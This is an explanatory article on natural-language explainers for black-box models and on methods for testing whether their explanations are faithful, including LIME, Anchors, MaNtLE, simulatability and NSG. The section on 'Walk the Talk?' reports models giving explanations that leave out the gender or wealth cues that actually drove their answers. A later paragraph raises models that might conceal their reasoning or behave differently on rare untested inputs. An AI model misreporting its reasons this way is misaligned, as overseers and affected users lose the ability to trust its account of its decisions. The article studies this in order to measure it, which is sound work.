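# Model-agnostic natural-language explainers for black-box language models

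## What does it mean to explain a black-box language model in words?

A model-agnostic natural-language explainer describes in ordinary sentences why a machine-learning model gave an answer, or what rule its answers follow, using only the model's inputs and outputs. It treats the model as a black box, meaning that users can send the model text and read what comes back but cannot see the computation in between. Most people who use a commercial language model are in that position. The approach grew out of work on classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. In the 2010s, researchers built tools for classifiers that score the importance of each word or table column. The two best-known systems that produce sentences instead of scores, MaNtLE and LMExplainer, both date from 2023, and neither fits the definition completely.

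Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, work with language models that act as judges: the model reads a text and returns a verdict, for instance as a safety filter. In their example a user types "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" and the judge wrongly returns "harmful". Suppose that a developer whose cooking app sits behind this filter wants to know why. An explainer could offer any of these:

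- Word scores: "cut off" counts towards harmful, "fish" and "cooking" count towards harmless.
- A sentence about this decision: harmful because of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, despite the culinary context and the genuine inquiry.
- A sentence about the judge's general rule: it returns "harmful" for requests about cutting up bodies, even when the context is cooking.

The first two come from Gajcin and colleagues, whose method for explaining single decisions is called CLoVE. The third is an invented example in the style of GloVE, their method for general rules. It would help the developer most, because it predicts the verdict on a future question about jointing a chicken. It is also a much broader claim than the other two, though it is based on the same fish example.

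The judge in this story is the target model, or target, which is the model whose behaviour someone wants explained. The explainer is the system that produces the explanation. It may be a second model, as in CLoVE, where a separate language model proposes the reasons because judges can often return only a verdict from a fixed list. The explainer may also be the target itself, in which case the explanation is called a self-explanation.

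All three explanations are post hoc, meaning that the explainer makes them after the target has answered and leaves the target unchanged. CAGE (2019) and WT5 (2020) are language models that instead produce a label and a justification together, with the aim of getting more labels right. An explainer is model-agnostic if it applies to any target, whatever its architecture. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue that this property is practical because a user can compare very different models with one tool and keep using it on future models.

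A local explanation accounts for one answer, while a global explanation accounts for the target's behaviour over many inputs. A set of local explanations does not automatically amount to a global one. As Ribeiro and colleagues note, a feature that matters a great deal for one input may hardly matter overall, and vice versa.

### Two older methods: LIME and Anchors

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, gives each word in an input a score for its contribution to the answer, which makes it a method of feature attribution. To explain the fish verdict, LIME makes many copies of the question with random words missing, sends every copy to the target and records the answers. It then fits a linear model *g*, which has one weight per word and adds up the weights of the words present. The weights are the ones that make this sum small:

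$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2$$

Here *x* is the original question, *z* is a copy, *z′* records which words the copy still contains, and *f(z)* is the target's answer. The factor π makes copies that are closer to the original count more. A cap on the number of words keeps the result short enough to read. If removing "cut" always changed the verdict to harmless and removing "some" never changed it, "cut" would get a large weight and "some" a weight near zero. The linear model is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the target near the original question and that people read in place of the target.

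All this takes a lot of queries. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain one prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees, which took a laptop under three seconds. Making the same number of calls to a large model behind a paid interface would be much more expensive. Menon, Zaman and Srivastava (2023), in *MaNtLE*, give this expense as one reason for wanting a method that needs only a few examples.

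LIME's inventors soon had a complaint of their own. The weights hold near one input, and nothing in the list shows where "near" ends. A sentiment classifier rates "This movie is not bad" as positive, and LIME duly gives "not" a positive weight. A reader who carries that lesson over to a sentence containing "not good" will predict the wrong answer. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, therefore search for a rule: a set of words *A* such that, while those words stay in place, changes to the rest almost never change the answer. Formally, *A* is an anchor for *x* if

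$$P\big(f(z)=f(x)\mid z \text{ contains } A\big)\ \ge\ \tau$$

with τ set at 0.95 in their experiments. For the film sentence the anchor is "not" together with "bad". The search starts from an empty rule and adds one word at a time, spending its queries on the candidates that look best so far, and stops when it can be confident that the rule clears the threshold.

The probability in that formula is the anchor's precision. The user trades coverage, the share of inputs to which the rule applies, for precision. If either "not" or "bad" is absent, the anchor gives no prediction. In one example from *A Sea of Words* (2022), an analysis of Anchors on text, 12% of the reviews contain the anchor, so the explanation does not apply to the other 88%. The Alan Turing Institute warns that the search may find no suitable rule if the precision requirement is very strict. The search is also slow, so *MAnchors*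 (2025) proposes storing old rules and reusing them to speed it up.

Both methods learn about the target from altered copies of the input. This is a bigger weakness for text than for tables, because removing words from a sentence can make it ungrammatical or meaningless. The 2018 paper replaces the missing words with similar ones of the same part of speech. The version of Anchors described in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) uses a placeholder instead, and *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) cautions that this can produce meaningless text that misleads the classifier. The explanation then depends partly on how the target handles meaningless text.

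### Why anyone wanted sentences

An anchor is already close to a sentence, and a short list of weighted words is not hard to read, so the case for explaining a model in natural language needs some evidence about users. Menon and colleagues cite an interview study by Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022), *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, which they say indicates that practitioners prefer language explanations that cover sub-groups of examples.

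Lakkaraju and colleagues held 30-minute interviews with 26 people who regularly used explanation methods at work. Fourteen were medical doctors who also did research and used models to diagnose diseases, from diabetes to rare cancers. The other twelve were policy researchers who studied models for financial decisions such as loan approvals. All of them had used local post hoc methods like LIME. Only 11 said they understood LIME's technical details, and none understood the inner workings of any other method. Participants usually looked at the five to eight features with the most influence on a prediction.

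The interviewers asked what participants liked and disliked about current explanations, what else an explanation would need for comfortable day-to-day use, and what they would want from an explanation given as a dialogue. They asked only two participants to choose between a single explanation and a dialogue, because the others had already brought up dialogue themselves.

| | Participants out of 26 |
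|---|---|
| Disliked that they could not converse with the explanation | 25 |
| Disliked that they could not follow up on it | 24 |
| Disliked not knowing how accurate it was | 24 |
| Disliked the limited explanations for subgroups | 21 |
| Called full conversations with the model important | 25 |
| Called better subgroup explanations important | 24 |

The summary in the MaNtLE paper combines two wishes that the interviewees expressed separately. They wanted natural language in the form of a conversation, which 25 of the 26 found missing. A single fixed sentence doesn't provide that, even in plain English. They also wanted explanations of groups, which MaNtLE does address. But the study recorded preferences and didn't measure whether doctors understand a model better with sentences than with scores. The models were also diagnostic and financial ones, so the interviews give only indirect support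 for explaining language models this way.

Lakkaraju and colleagues illustrated what they had in mind with a mock dialogue about a lung-cancer model. The user asks why the model rated certain women over 65 as high risk. The reply is that they were mostly smokers and that living in a large city also counted, with a chart of average feature importance underneath. This is a verbalised attribution, a set of feature scores rewritten as sentences. The reply also includes a claim of high confidence in the explanation, which addresses a complaint from 24 interviewees that they had no measure of accuracy. One said, "I don't know anything about how correct the explanation is!"

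### Plausible and false

Researchers use two terms to describe what worried that doctor or policy researcher. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what determined the target's answer, and plausibility is how convincing it seems to a reader. The two vary independently, and a gap between them is harder to spot when the explanation is written in sentences than when it is a set of word scores.

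A faithful explanation can seem implausible. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME, applied to one prediction, identified "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers, rather than the religious vocabulary most people would expect. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation was useful because it showed that the classifier would fail on posts from other sources.

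*LMExplainer* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes an example of the opposite case in an appendix. A question-answering model had to choose what parents tell a child to do on the weekend, and it wrongly picked "Clean room". LMExplainer ranked the concepts that supposedly drove the answer, with "Place Baseball", "Asleep", "Subway", "Ups" and "Mentors" at the top. A language model then turned the list into a prose explanation. According to this explanation, the subway could symbolise daily routines, "Ups" might relate to picking things up, and the concepts together pointed to responsibility and organisation. The text is grammatical and reads like an argument, but the language model that wrote it supplied the connections. It was instructed to explain why each concept supported the chosen answer, with no option to say that a concept didn't.

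A language model has learned from human writing how people justify things, so it can take a question and an answer and compose a reason that a sensible person might have had, without any information about how the target model produced the answer. The problem remains when the target model explains its own answers. Gajcin and colleagues cite several studies in which self-explanations sounded persuasive but were not causally connected to the decision.

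The word "faithful" can also mislead. When Menon and colleagues call an explanation faithful, they mean that applying it reproduces the target's answers on the examples given. Others call this fidelity, as their footnote acknowledges, and it is a weaker property than identifying the reason for those answers. If every blocked cooking question in a sample mentions both a knife and a head, a rule about knives and a rule about heads will reproduce the verdicts equally well, even if only one of them, or neither, is the reason the questions were blocked.

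### How much of the target the explainer can reach

"Black box" covers several situations, and a method that works in one may be impossible in another. From least access to most:

1. Text only. The user reads a free-form reply, as in a chat window. A self-explanation needs nothing more, since the user simply asks for it.
2. A label. The target returns one of a fixed set of outcomes, such as harmful or harmless. Anchors can work with this, because it checks only whether the label stayed the same. So can MaNtLE.
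3. A probability or other score. LIME accepts a plain yes or no but can also use the probability of each answer. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models*, go further and require a continuous number. Their method, SASC, ranks short phrases by the size of the response, and a yes or a no would leave most phrases tied.
4. Embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents text internally. LMExplainer needs these.
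5. Full weights. With these a researcher can compute gradients, which measure how the output shifts when the input changes slightly. Twelve of the 26 people in the interview study used methods of this kind.

A method that works at one level also works at every later level, where the user has more access. People outside the company that owns the model usually can't use levels four and five. The term "black box" can be ambiguous. In the SASC paper, Singh and colleagues call a module a black box if they have only its inputs and outputs, but many of the modules they explain are components inside BERT, an older language model. Reading a component's output requires access to the model around it.

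| Method | What it explains | What it needs from the target | Local or global |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaNtLE, Menon and colleagues | Classifiers of tabular data | Labels for about ten rows | In between: a rule for a group of rows |
| LMExplainer, Chen and colleagues | Multiple-choice answers from a language model combined with a trained graph network | Embeddings | Local |
| SASC, Singh and colleagues | Any function that turns text into a number | A continuous score | Global, but only for the strongest responses |
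| CLoVE and GloVE, Gajcin and colleagues | Verdicts of a language-model judge | Labels | CLoVE local, GloVE global |
| Verbalised attributions | Feature scores from another method | Whatever that method needs: labels or probabilities for LIME, weights for gradients | Usually local; averages can cover a group |
| Self-explanations | The target's own answer | Text | Local |

Readers most often misplace the first two rows. MaNtLE uses a language model to explain classifiers of tabular data, not to explain other language models. It takes rows of data with the classifier's label for each and returns a rule such as "If degree not equal to HS, then income is seldom <=50K", where HS stands for high school. It is fully model-agnostic for tabular data because it never accesses the classifier itself. Menon and colleagues state in their limitations that raw text is out of scope.

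LMExplainer concerns language models, but it is not a black-box method, because it reads the model's embeddings and trains a new network on top of them. The answer it explains comes from the model and the new network together. Chen and colleagues open by naming GPT-4 as an example of a model whose opaque decisions reduce trust. In their experiments, they attached LMExplainer to RoBERTa-large and Llama-2-7B, whose weights anyone can download, and used GPT-4 to write and grade explanations.

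## How can an explanation be tested when only the model's answers are visible?

Someone who sees only a model's answers can test an explanation by using it to predict answers and checking the predictions against what the model returns. They can also compare the explanation's wording with another text or ask readers how good it seems, but neither method involves the model's behaviour. They cannot compare the explanation with the computation that produced the answers.

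### Wording and ratings

The easiest test compares an explanation with a reference, usually one that a person wrote for the same input. BLEU and ROUGE, which come from machine translation and summarisation, count shared words and word sequences. *Explaining Documents' Relevance to Search Queries* (2021) scores explanations with ROUGE-1 for single words, ROUGE-2 for pairs and ROUGE-L for the longest sequence the two texts share. BERTScore compares embeddings of the words, so it can give credit for a paraphrase. *BERTScore* (2019) compared metrics with people's judgements of whether shortened texts had kept their meaning. The version of BERTScore that measures how much of the reference a text covers had a correlation of 0.64 with those judgements, compared with 0.46 for BLEU.

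These measures can miss a change in meaning caused by one small word. If "except" replaces "even" in the sentence "The judge blocks questions about cutting up bodies, even when the context is cooking," 13 of the 14 words still match, but the new sentence predicts the opposite verdict on the fish question.

The human-written reference explanation is a bigger problem than the way BLEU counts word overlap. A person who explains why an answer is right describes the task and knows nothing about the target model. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, point out that when the correct answer is A and the model answers B, an explanation that argues for A gets the higher BLEU score, although the model never gave that answer. They compared models that judge whether one sentence follows from another and explain their judgement. Two of the models had almost identical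 BLEU scores, 19.5 and 19.4, but on the paper's measure of how much an explanation helps a reader predict the model, one scored −15.8 points and the other +4.3. The references themselves may also be poor. The survey *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021) cites evidence that human explanations in several datasets leave out information needed to justify the label.

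Word overlap makes more sense as a test when researchers wrote the rule that generated the labels, because the reference explanation is then known to be correct. Menon and colleagues had such rules for MaNtLE's synthetic tasks, but MaNtLE tended to use words like "seldom" and "certainly" in its explanations regardless of the task, and its BLEU scores were highest on the tasks whose true rules contained such words.

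People, or a language model in their place, can rate an explanation without comparing it to a reference. Overlap with a reference is a poor substitute for human ratings. Across 3,566 rated explanations in *e-ViL* (2021), the best correlation between any automatic measure and the human scores was 0.293. But ratings measure plausibility, which can be unrelated to how well an explanation predicts the model's other answers. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) collected four explanations per question and found a correlation of only 0.012 between the two. The raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.388, so they partly agreed on something other than predictive value. Hase and colleagues analysed 902 ratings from crowd workers and found that the strongest predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

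Raters who see one question, one answer and one explanation have no information about what the target model does on other questions, and neither does GPT-4 when it grades LMExplainer's output. Ratings can show that readers find an explanation clear, or that they prefer it to a list of scores. Chen and colleagues conclude from their result that training a model to write explanations people approve of may not make those explanations any more accurate about the model.

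### Reproducing the target's answers

A better test applies the explanation and compares the result with what the target did. Fidelity does this on the inputs that the explainer saw:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[e(x_i)=f(x_i)\big]$$

Here *f(x)* is the target's answer, *e(x)* is the answer that follows from the explanation, and the bracket equals 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. Simulatability uses the same formula on inputs that the explainer did not see. Menon and colleagues work out *e(x)* with a program that parses MaNtLE's if-then rules and applies them the same way every time. If the explanation is free prose, a person or a language model has to read it and work out *e(x)*, and the reader's mistakes affect the score.

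Suppose an explainer sees ten verdicts from the judge behind the cooking app, eight that allow the question and two that block it, and writes a rule that fits nine of them. The developer then sends the judge 100 new questions, and it allows 80 and blocks 20. The rule correctly predicts 72 of these verdicts, while the explanation "it always allows" correctly predicts 80. The last two columns of the table below show one possible breakdown of the rule's 72 correct predictions.

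| | Shown verdicts | New verdicts | Blocked questions predicted | Allowed questions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | 9 of 10 | 72 of 100 | 8 of 20 | 64 of 80 |
| "Always allows" | 8 of 10 | 80 of 100 | 0 of 20 | 80 of 80 |

Chance and selection can explain the drop from 90% to 72%. A rule that is right 72% of the time in general will fit at least nine of ten cases about 18% of the time by luck. Writing several rules and keeping the best one makes such a lucky fit more likely. With 20 such rules whose errors were independent, the chance that at least one fits nine or more cases is about 98%. Real candidates resemble one another, so the true figure would be lower, but the selected rule's score on the shown cases is still biased upwards.

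MaNtLE can write a single rule, or it can write several and return the one that best fits the rows it was shown. For a logistic regression model that predicts whether a convict will reoffend, choosing the best of several rules raised fidelity on the shown rows from 53.9% to 70.9%, but on unseen rows only from 50.6% to 51.6%. On income data, the same change raised fidelity on unseen rows from 49.2% to 57.4%. Fidelity on the shown rows rose by 17 or 18 points in both cases, so the difference could be detected only on rows that played no part in writing or choosing the rule.

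Comparing the rule with "always allows" accounts for base rates. When a target gives one answer most of the time, an explanation can score well just by predicting that answer, so 80% may be a good result on one dataset and worthless on another. On the shown verdicts, the rule predicted one more case correctly than "always allows" did.

Accuracy can also understate how informative a rule is. In the table, the rule predicts a block for 24 questions, and the judge blocks eight of them. That is one in three, compared with one in five across all questions, so the rule contains some information about what gets blocked, while "always allows" contains none. Averaging the accuracy on blocked questions with the accuracy on allowed questions gives the rule 60% and "always allows" 50%. A developer who wants to know why customers are complaining will care more about that comparison than about overall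 accuracy.

### New questions for a free-form explanation

Unlike a rule about table rows, which applies to any new row, a prose explanation of one answer is irrelevant to most new questions. Chen and colleagues therefore write new questions to suit the explanation, and they call the property they measure counterfactual simulatability. In their example, GPT-4 says that a BLT, a bacon sandwich, is hard to get in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it says that it isn't.

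For each explanation, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write follow-up questions, ten in the case of yes/no questions about general facts. Human annotators decide whether the explanation implies an answer to each one. They must stick to the explanation where it is relevant, even if it is wrong, and may use common sense to fill the gaps. Questions to which no answer follows drop out, leaving a set *C\**. Precision is the share of these on which the reader's inference *h(x′)* matches the target's real answer *f(x′)*:

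$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x'\in C^*}\mathbf{1}\big[h(x')=f(x')\big]$$

Generality is one minus the average similarity α between pairs of questions in the set:

$$\text{generality}=1-\frac{1}{|C^*|(|C^*|-1)}\sum_{x'\neq x''}\alpha(x',x'')$$

An explanation about all birds covers more varied questions than one about eagles, so it has higher generality. It may still be wrong about penguins. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between an explanation's generality and how often it is right.

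To check that precision responds to bad explanations, the researchers made the model justify an answer it had not chosen, on questions it had originally got right. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. This suggests that precision can detect gross errors, but it doesn't show how much an ordinary explanation contributes, because precision has no baseline. A reader who knew only the original answer, and guessed that the model would give the same one again, might also do quite well.

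### Gain over a reader with no explanation

The remedy is to run the test twice, with and without the explanation, and subtract. Hase and colleagues did this in 2020, with a language model as the reader. Their reader had to predict the answer that the explanation was about, which created a difficulty: an explanation such as "this is harmful because it describes violence" states the answer outright. By their estimate, human explanations gave away the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. They therefore split the explanations into a leaking group, where the reader can name the answer from the explanation alone, and a non-leaking group. They compute the gain in each and average the two:

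$$\text{LAS}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}}+\text{gain}_{\text{non-leaking}}\big)$$

LAS stands for leakage-adjusted simulatability. Equal weights stop the larger group from dominating the score.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, combine the subtraction with new questions. Their reader always sees the original question, the target's answer to it and the new question, so the explanation gets no credit for repeating the answer. They then divide by the largest improvement that was possible, and call the result Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG:

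$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If explanations raise the reader's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, NSG is 0.10/0.30, or 0.33. If they raise it from 0.90 to 0.93, NSG is 0.03/0.10, or 0.30. The first gain in accuracy is more than three times as large, but in both cases the explanations removed about a third of the reader's errors. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they misled the reader.

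The division makes NSG more sensitive to individual predictions when the baseline is high. With 100 questions, one prediction going the other way moves NSG by 0.10 if the baseline is 0.90, but by only 0.03 if the baseline is 0.70. Datasets where the target is already easy to predict therefore need many more questions before their scores should be compared.

A score of 1 may also be out of reach, because many language models answer the same question differently on different runs, and an explanation can't predict random variation. Mayne and colleagues estimated the best possible score as that of a reader who always predicts the target's most likely answer. For two open models, Qwen3-32B and gemma-3-27B-it, this ceiling was 77.8% and 91.0% respectively.

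The gain also depends on the reader. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave the same explanations to a weaker and a stronger language model. The average gain was about twice as large for the weaker one, because the stronger one already predicted well without help. A reader may also repeat the target's original answer as its guess for the new question, which Hong and Roth measure separately. So a gain is specific to a combination of target, explanation, reader and question set, and comparing gains from papers with different readers is risky.

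NSG is an average, so it can be positive even when some explanations made predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues call a case "highly misleading" when the explanation leads all of their reader models to the wrong prediction. To find which features are involved, they divide the rate of such cases when a feature changes between the two inputs by the rate when it stays the same. A ratio above 1 suggests that the target's explanations describe its use of that feature poorly.

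### Checking whether the named reasons move the answer

All of these scores measure how useful an explanation is for prediction. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) checks the explanation's content more directly, still using only inputs and outputs. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. In 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations referred to traits and skills, and often to age, but never to gender. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, GPT-3.5 chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

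Their method turns this into a score. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as age or gender, and writes edited versions in which one concept changes or disappears. The target answers every version many times, 50 in their experiments. The causal effect of a concept *C* is the average distance between the target's answers before and after the edit:

$$\text{CE}(x,C)=\frac{1}{|V'|}\sum_{c'\in V'}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y\mid x_{c\to c'})\,\|\,P(Y\mid x)\big)$$

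*V′* is the set of alternative values for the concept, *P(Y | x)* is the share of runs that give each answer, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For the nurse question, a change in the answer shares from 26% and 74% to 70% and 30% gives about 0.42. The second quantity, the explanation-implied effect (EE), is the share of explanations, over the original and edited questions, that present the concept as a reason, and it is zero for gender. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between CE and EE across its concepts.

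In one test question, a rich man and a low-income man are at a bake sale. One is asking for help with measurements, the other is checking the oven, and the model must say who is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined and cited the ambiguity of the situation.

| Concept | Effect on GPT-4o's answer (CE) | Share of explanations citing it (EE) |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
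| The activity they signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 |

When the edit removed the men's wealth, GPT-4o often picked the man who was asking for help, although the situation was just as ambiguous as before. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the model refuse to choose when a social group is mentioned, and that the explanation omits this. The omission can't be seen from the correlation alone, so it is useful to read the table as well.

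The correlation is unreliable with only three concepts, because one value can reverse it. GPT-4o's score on the bake-sale question is −0.34, with a 90% interval from −0.92 to 0.28, even after the researchers used a statistical model that pools information from similar concepts in other questions. They tested 30 questions per dataset. The editing model sometimes makes mistakes, and the method can fail when concepts are correlated. For example, if a job application states both age and years of experience, deleting the age leaves most of the information in place, so age will seem not to matter.

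### Which new inputs are fair?

Every test on new inputs depends on who chooses the inputs, and researchers disagree about how to choose them. *Walk the Talk?* edits one concept at a time, so a changed answer can be attributed to that concept. Mayne and colleagues object that single edits miss the effects of combinations. For example, a model might predict heart disease only when a patient is over 60 and has high cholesterol. For a 45-year-old with normal cholesterol, changing age or cholesterol alone doesn't change the answer, so both measured effects are zero, and an explanation that correctly names both factors looks unfaithful.

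Inserting random words into the input is easy to automate but produces text that nobody would write, as does LIME when it deletes words. Edits by a language model read better but can be irrelevant or impossible. When Mayne and colleagues applied the editing method from *Walk the Talk?* to breast-cancer records, some of the edited records were medically inconsistent.

Another problem is that when a language model writes the test questions to fit the explanation, as in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, the explanation affects how hard the test is. A cautious explanation leads to easy questions close to the original, while an ambitious one leads to harder questions. The generality score is meant to reveal this, but it can do so only if it is reported together with the precision score.

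Follow-up questions can also test knowledge that the explanation doesn't cover. One of the sample questions that Chen and colleagues gave their question-writing model is whether a bee hummingbird could balance a scale with a pea on it. The sample answer is no, because the bird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1. The follow-up is whether a pea could balance a dollar bill, and the expected answer is yes, because a dollar bill also weighs about a gram. But the explanation doesn't mention dollar bills. If the target's figure for a dollar bill is 5 grams, it will answer no, even though it is comparing weights just as it did before. The test then marks the explanation as wrong because the target has the wrong weight for a dollar bill.

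Chen and colleagues knew about this kind of mismatch but told annotators to use human knowledge, because probing what the target knows for every question would take too long. That choice has some merit, since a real user would make the same wrong prediction. But Mayne and colleagues are right that it confounds the result when the goal is to judge whether the explanation describes the target's reasoning.

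Mayne and colleagues take new inputs from real data. They convert each row in tables of patients, employees and bank customers into a written description and pair it with other rows that differ in at most two features. These neighbours are realistic, close to the original and independent of what the explanation says, and they allow for combinations of features. Each set also includes both correct outcomes, which only partly controls how often the target's own answer changes. But when two features change together, nobody can tell which one mattered, and unusual people have few neighbours. Most questions put to a language model also don't come from a table. For a test on questions about social bias, they had to go back to inputs edited by a language model, using a method based on the one they had criticised.

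Real neighbours seem better for testing whether an explanation helps with cases that are likely to come up, and single edits for testing whether one named factor makes a difference. Researchers should not pick the inputs by the result. Hong and Roth compared several ways of editing questions, such as replacing "all" with "some" or swapping a word for a near-synonym, and they regard the kinds of edit that produce larger gains as more informative tests. The kinds that did best varied with the strength of the reader. Choosing a question set because explanations look helpful on it repeats the selection effect from the cooking-app rule, this time in the choice of test.

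### Same answers, different reasons

Simulatability and gain share fidelity's weakness, even with ideal inputs: a rule can reproduce the answers without giving the reason for them. Suppose one judge blocks any message containing the word "cut" together with a body part, while another estimates how violent the described act is. If they return the same verdict on every test question, an explanation that describes the word rule gets full marks for both judges, even though the second doesn't use that rule.

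Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model. But an unfaithful explanation could also help, by supplying useful information about the task. To test for this, they replace the target model's explanation with one from a different model that gave the same answer, and most of the improvement in prediction remains. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found something similar with reading-comprehension questions. Seeing the step-by-step reasoning of Llama-3-8B-Instruct made predictions of its own answers 24.0 percentage points more accurate, and predictions of other models' answers 18.2 points more accurate on average. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore did not require information specific to Llama.

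There is also no agreed measure of faithfulness, so a claim that an explanation is faithful means little without the name of the measure. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) ranked models' explanations by two published faithfulness measures and found that the two rankings can differ substantially.

The usual reply is that users need to predict the model's answers. The developer of the cooking app wants to know which questions the filter will block, and either account of the judge is enough for that. A complete description of the mechanism might not help. Chen and colleagues observe that a model's raw weights are perfectly faithful by definition, but no human can predict anything by reading them. If two mechanisms gave the same answer to every possible input, the difference between them would never affect anyone who only uses the answers.

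I think this reply is right for the developer's everyday purposes, but

 it stops holding once the inputs move beyond the tested ones. "How do I carve a roast chicken?" doesn't contain the word "cut", so the two judges may part ways there, and an explanation that had predicted every earlier verdict will fail without warning. Repair is another limit. Telling customers to avoid one word would get round the first judge and do nothing about the second.

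Predicting a model's answers is also not enough when the reason for them matters. In past hiring data, a rule about career breaks might predict a model's choices as well as a rule about gender, and a rejected applicant has good reason to care which rule the model follows. Editing the input, as in *Walk the Talk?*, can help because it separates factors that usually occur together. These edits identify which parts of the input matter, but not how the model uses them.

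The reply is weakest for a model that has an incentive to misreport its reasons. Mayne and colleagues measured explanations where models had no obvious incentive to do this, and they leave open how the results relate to models that might try to conceal their reasoning. They also caution that an average-case measure may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. A model that behaves as explained on 7,000 ordinary questions could still follow a different rule on a rare question outside the test set.

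## How does MaNtLE turn a dozen predictions into a rule?

MaNtLE reads about ten rows of a table, each with the label that a classifier gave it, and writes one if-then sentence that fits them. Menon and colleagues built it by training a language model on roughly 200,000 artificial tables whose rules they knew. MaNtLE sends the classifier no further queries, which makes it inexpensive to run, but its explanation then depends on only about ten labels. A rule can easily fit that few labels by luck, and the published results suggest that this happened often.

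### Training on tables with known rules

MaNtLE is built on T5-Large, a 2020 language model that takes in text and produces text, so the table must first be written as text. A row with "yes" in column *a*, 2 in column *b* and the label True becomes "a equal to yes. b equal to 2. lbl equal to True." The input consists of the numbered rows joined together, followed by the word "explanation:" and a marker for missing text. T5 was originally trained to fill gaps in passages, and MaNtLE fills this one with the explanation.

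The model also needed thousands of tables paired with correct explanations. Nobody has those for real classifiers, so Menon and colleagues used a program that generated a rule from a template and then produced rows that follow it. In one example, the rule is "If hwyw greater than 1528, then 5". Rows with 7826 and 6668 in the hwyw column have the label 5, and a row with 1201 has the label "Not 5". During training, the model learned to write the rule from the rows.

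The column names are random four-letter strings because the model learned less well in early experiments that reused ordinary names across tables with different rules. MaNtLE therefore learned to look for patterns in the values alone. It could not learn, for example, that people with degrees usually earn more, which matters when comparing it with newer systems.

The templates vary in three respects:

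| | Options |
|---|---|
| Quantifier | None, or a word such as "seldom" or "certainly" |
| Conditions | One, two joined by AND or OR, or a nested combination |
| Negation | None, in the condition, in the label, or in both |

That makes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 kinds of rule, with about 8,000 tables for each. Each quantifier stands for a frequency, so the rules allow for exceptions. For example, "certainly" means 95% of the time.

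MaNtLE explains one label at a time. If a classifier sorts animals into eagles, owls and penguins and the user asks about eagles, the other two labels become "not eagle", so explaining all three labels takes three runs.

MaNtLE's input can hold 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), enough for 10 to 12 rows with five columns, and its output can hold 64. In each training input, at least a tenth of the rows had the label in question and at least a tenth did not, because the model works by contrasting the two groups. Training took about 25 days on a single graphics processor. The trained model, which Menon and colleagues have put online, can take a new table without further training.

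### Choosing among candidate sentences

A language model can produce many sentences from the same input, so Menon and colleagues tried three ways of choosing one. Greedy decoding takes the sentence the model rates as most likely. Beam search keeps the 20 most promising sentences as the model writes them. A program then applies each one to the rows in the input and returns the one that reproduces the most labels. The 20 sentences often used the same feature. Per-feature decoding avoids this by starting the sentence for the model with each column name in turn ("If degree", "If hours" and so on). The program then picks the sentence that fits best.

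In the example below, the first four rows come from an illustration in the MaNtLE paper. The other six rows and the candidate sentences are invented. HS, BS and MS stand for high school, bachelor's degree and master's degree.

| Row | Degree | Hours per week | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HS | 29 | not >50K |
| 2 | BS | 40 | >50K |
| 3 | MS | 36 | >50K |
| 4 | BS | 50 | >50K |
| 5 | HS | 45 | not >50K |
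| 6 | HS | 60 | >50K |
| 7 | BS | 20 | not >50K |
| 8 | MS | 42 | >50K |
| 9 | HS | 30 | not >50K |
| 10 | BS | 38 | >50K |

Suppose MaNtLE's most likely sentence is "If hours greater than 39, then income is likely >50K". Scoring counts every row that fails the condition as a prediction of "not >50K". The sentence gets rows 3, 5 and 10 wrong, so it matches seven of the ten labels. Greedy decoding would return this sentence without scoring it against the labels.

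Beam search might add "If hours greater than 40", which matches six labels, and "If hours not lesser than 45", which matches five. All three candidates are about hours, so the first one wins again. Per-feature decoding also forces a sentence that begins with "If degree":

*If degree not equal to HS, then income is likely >50K.*

This one is wrong only about rows 6 and 7. It matches eight labels, so the program returns it.

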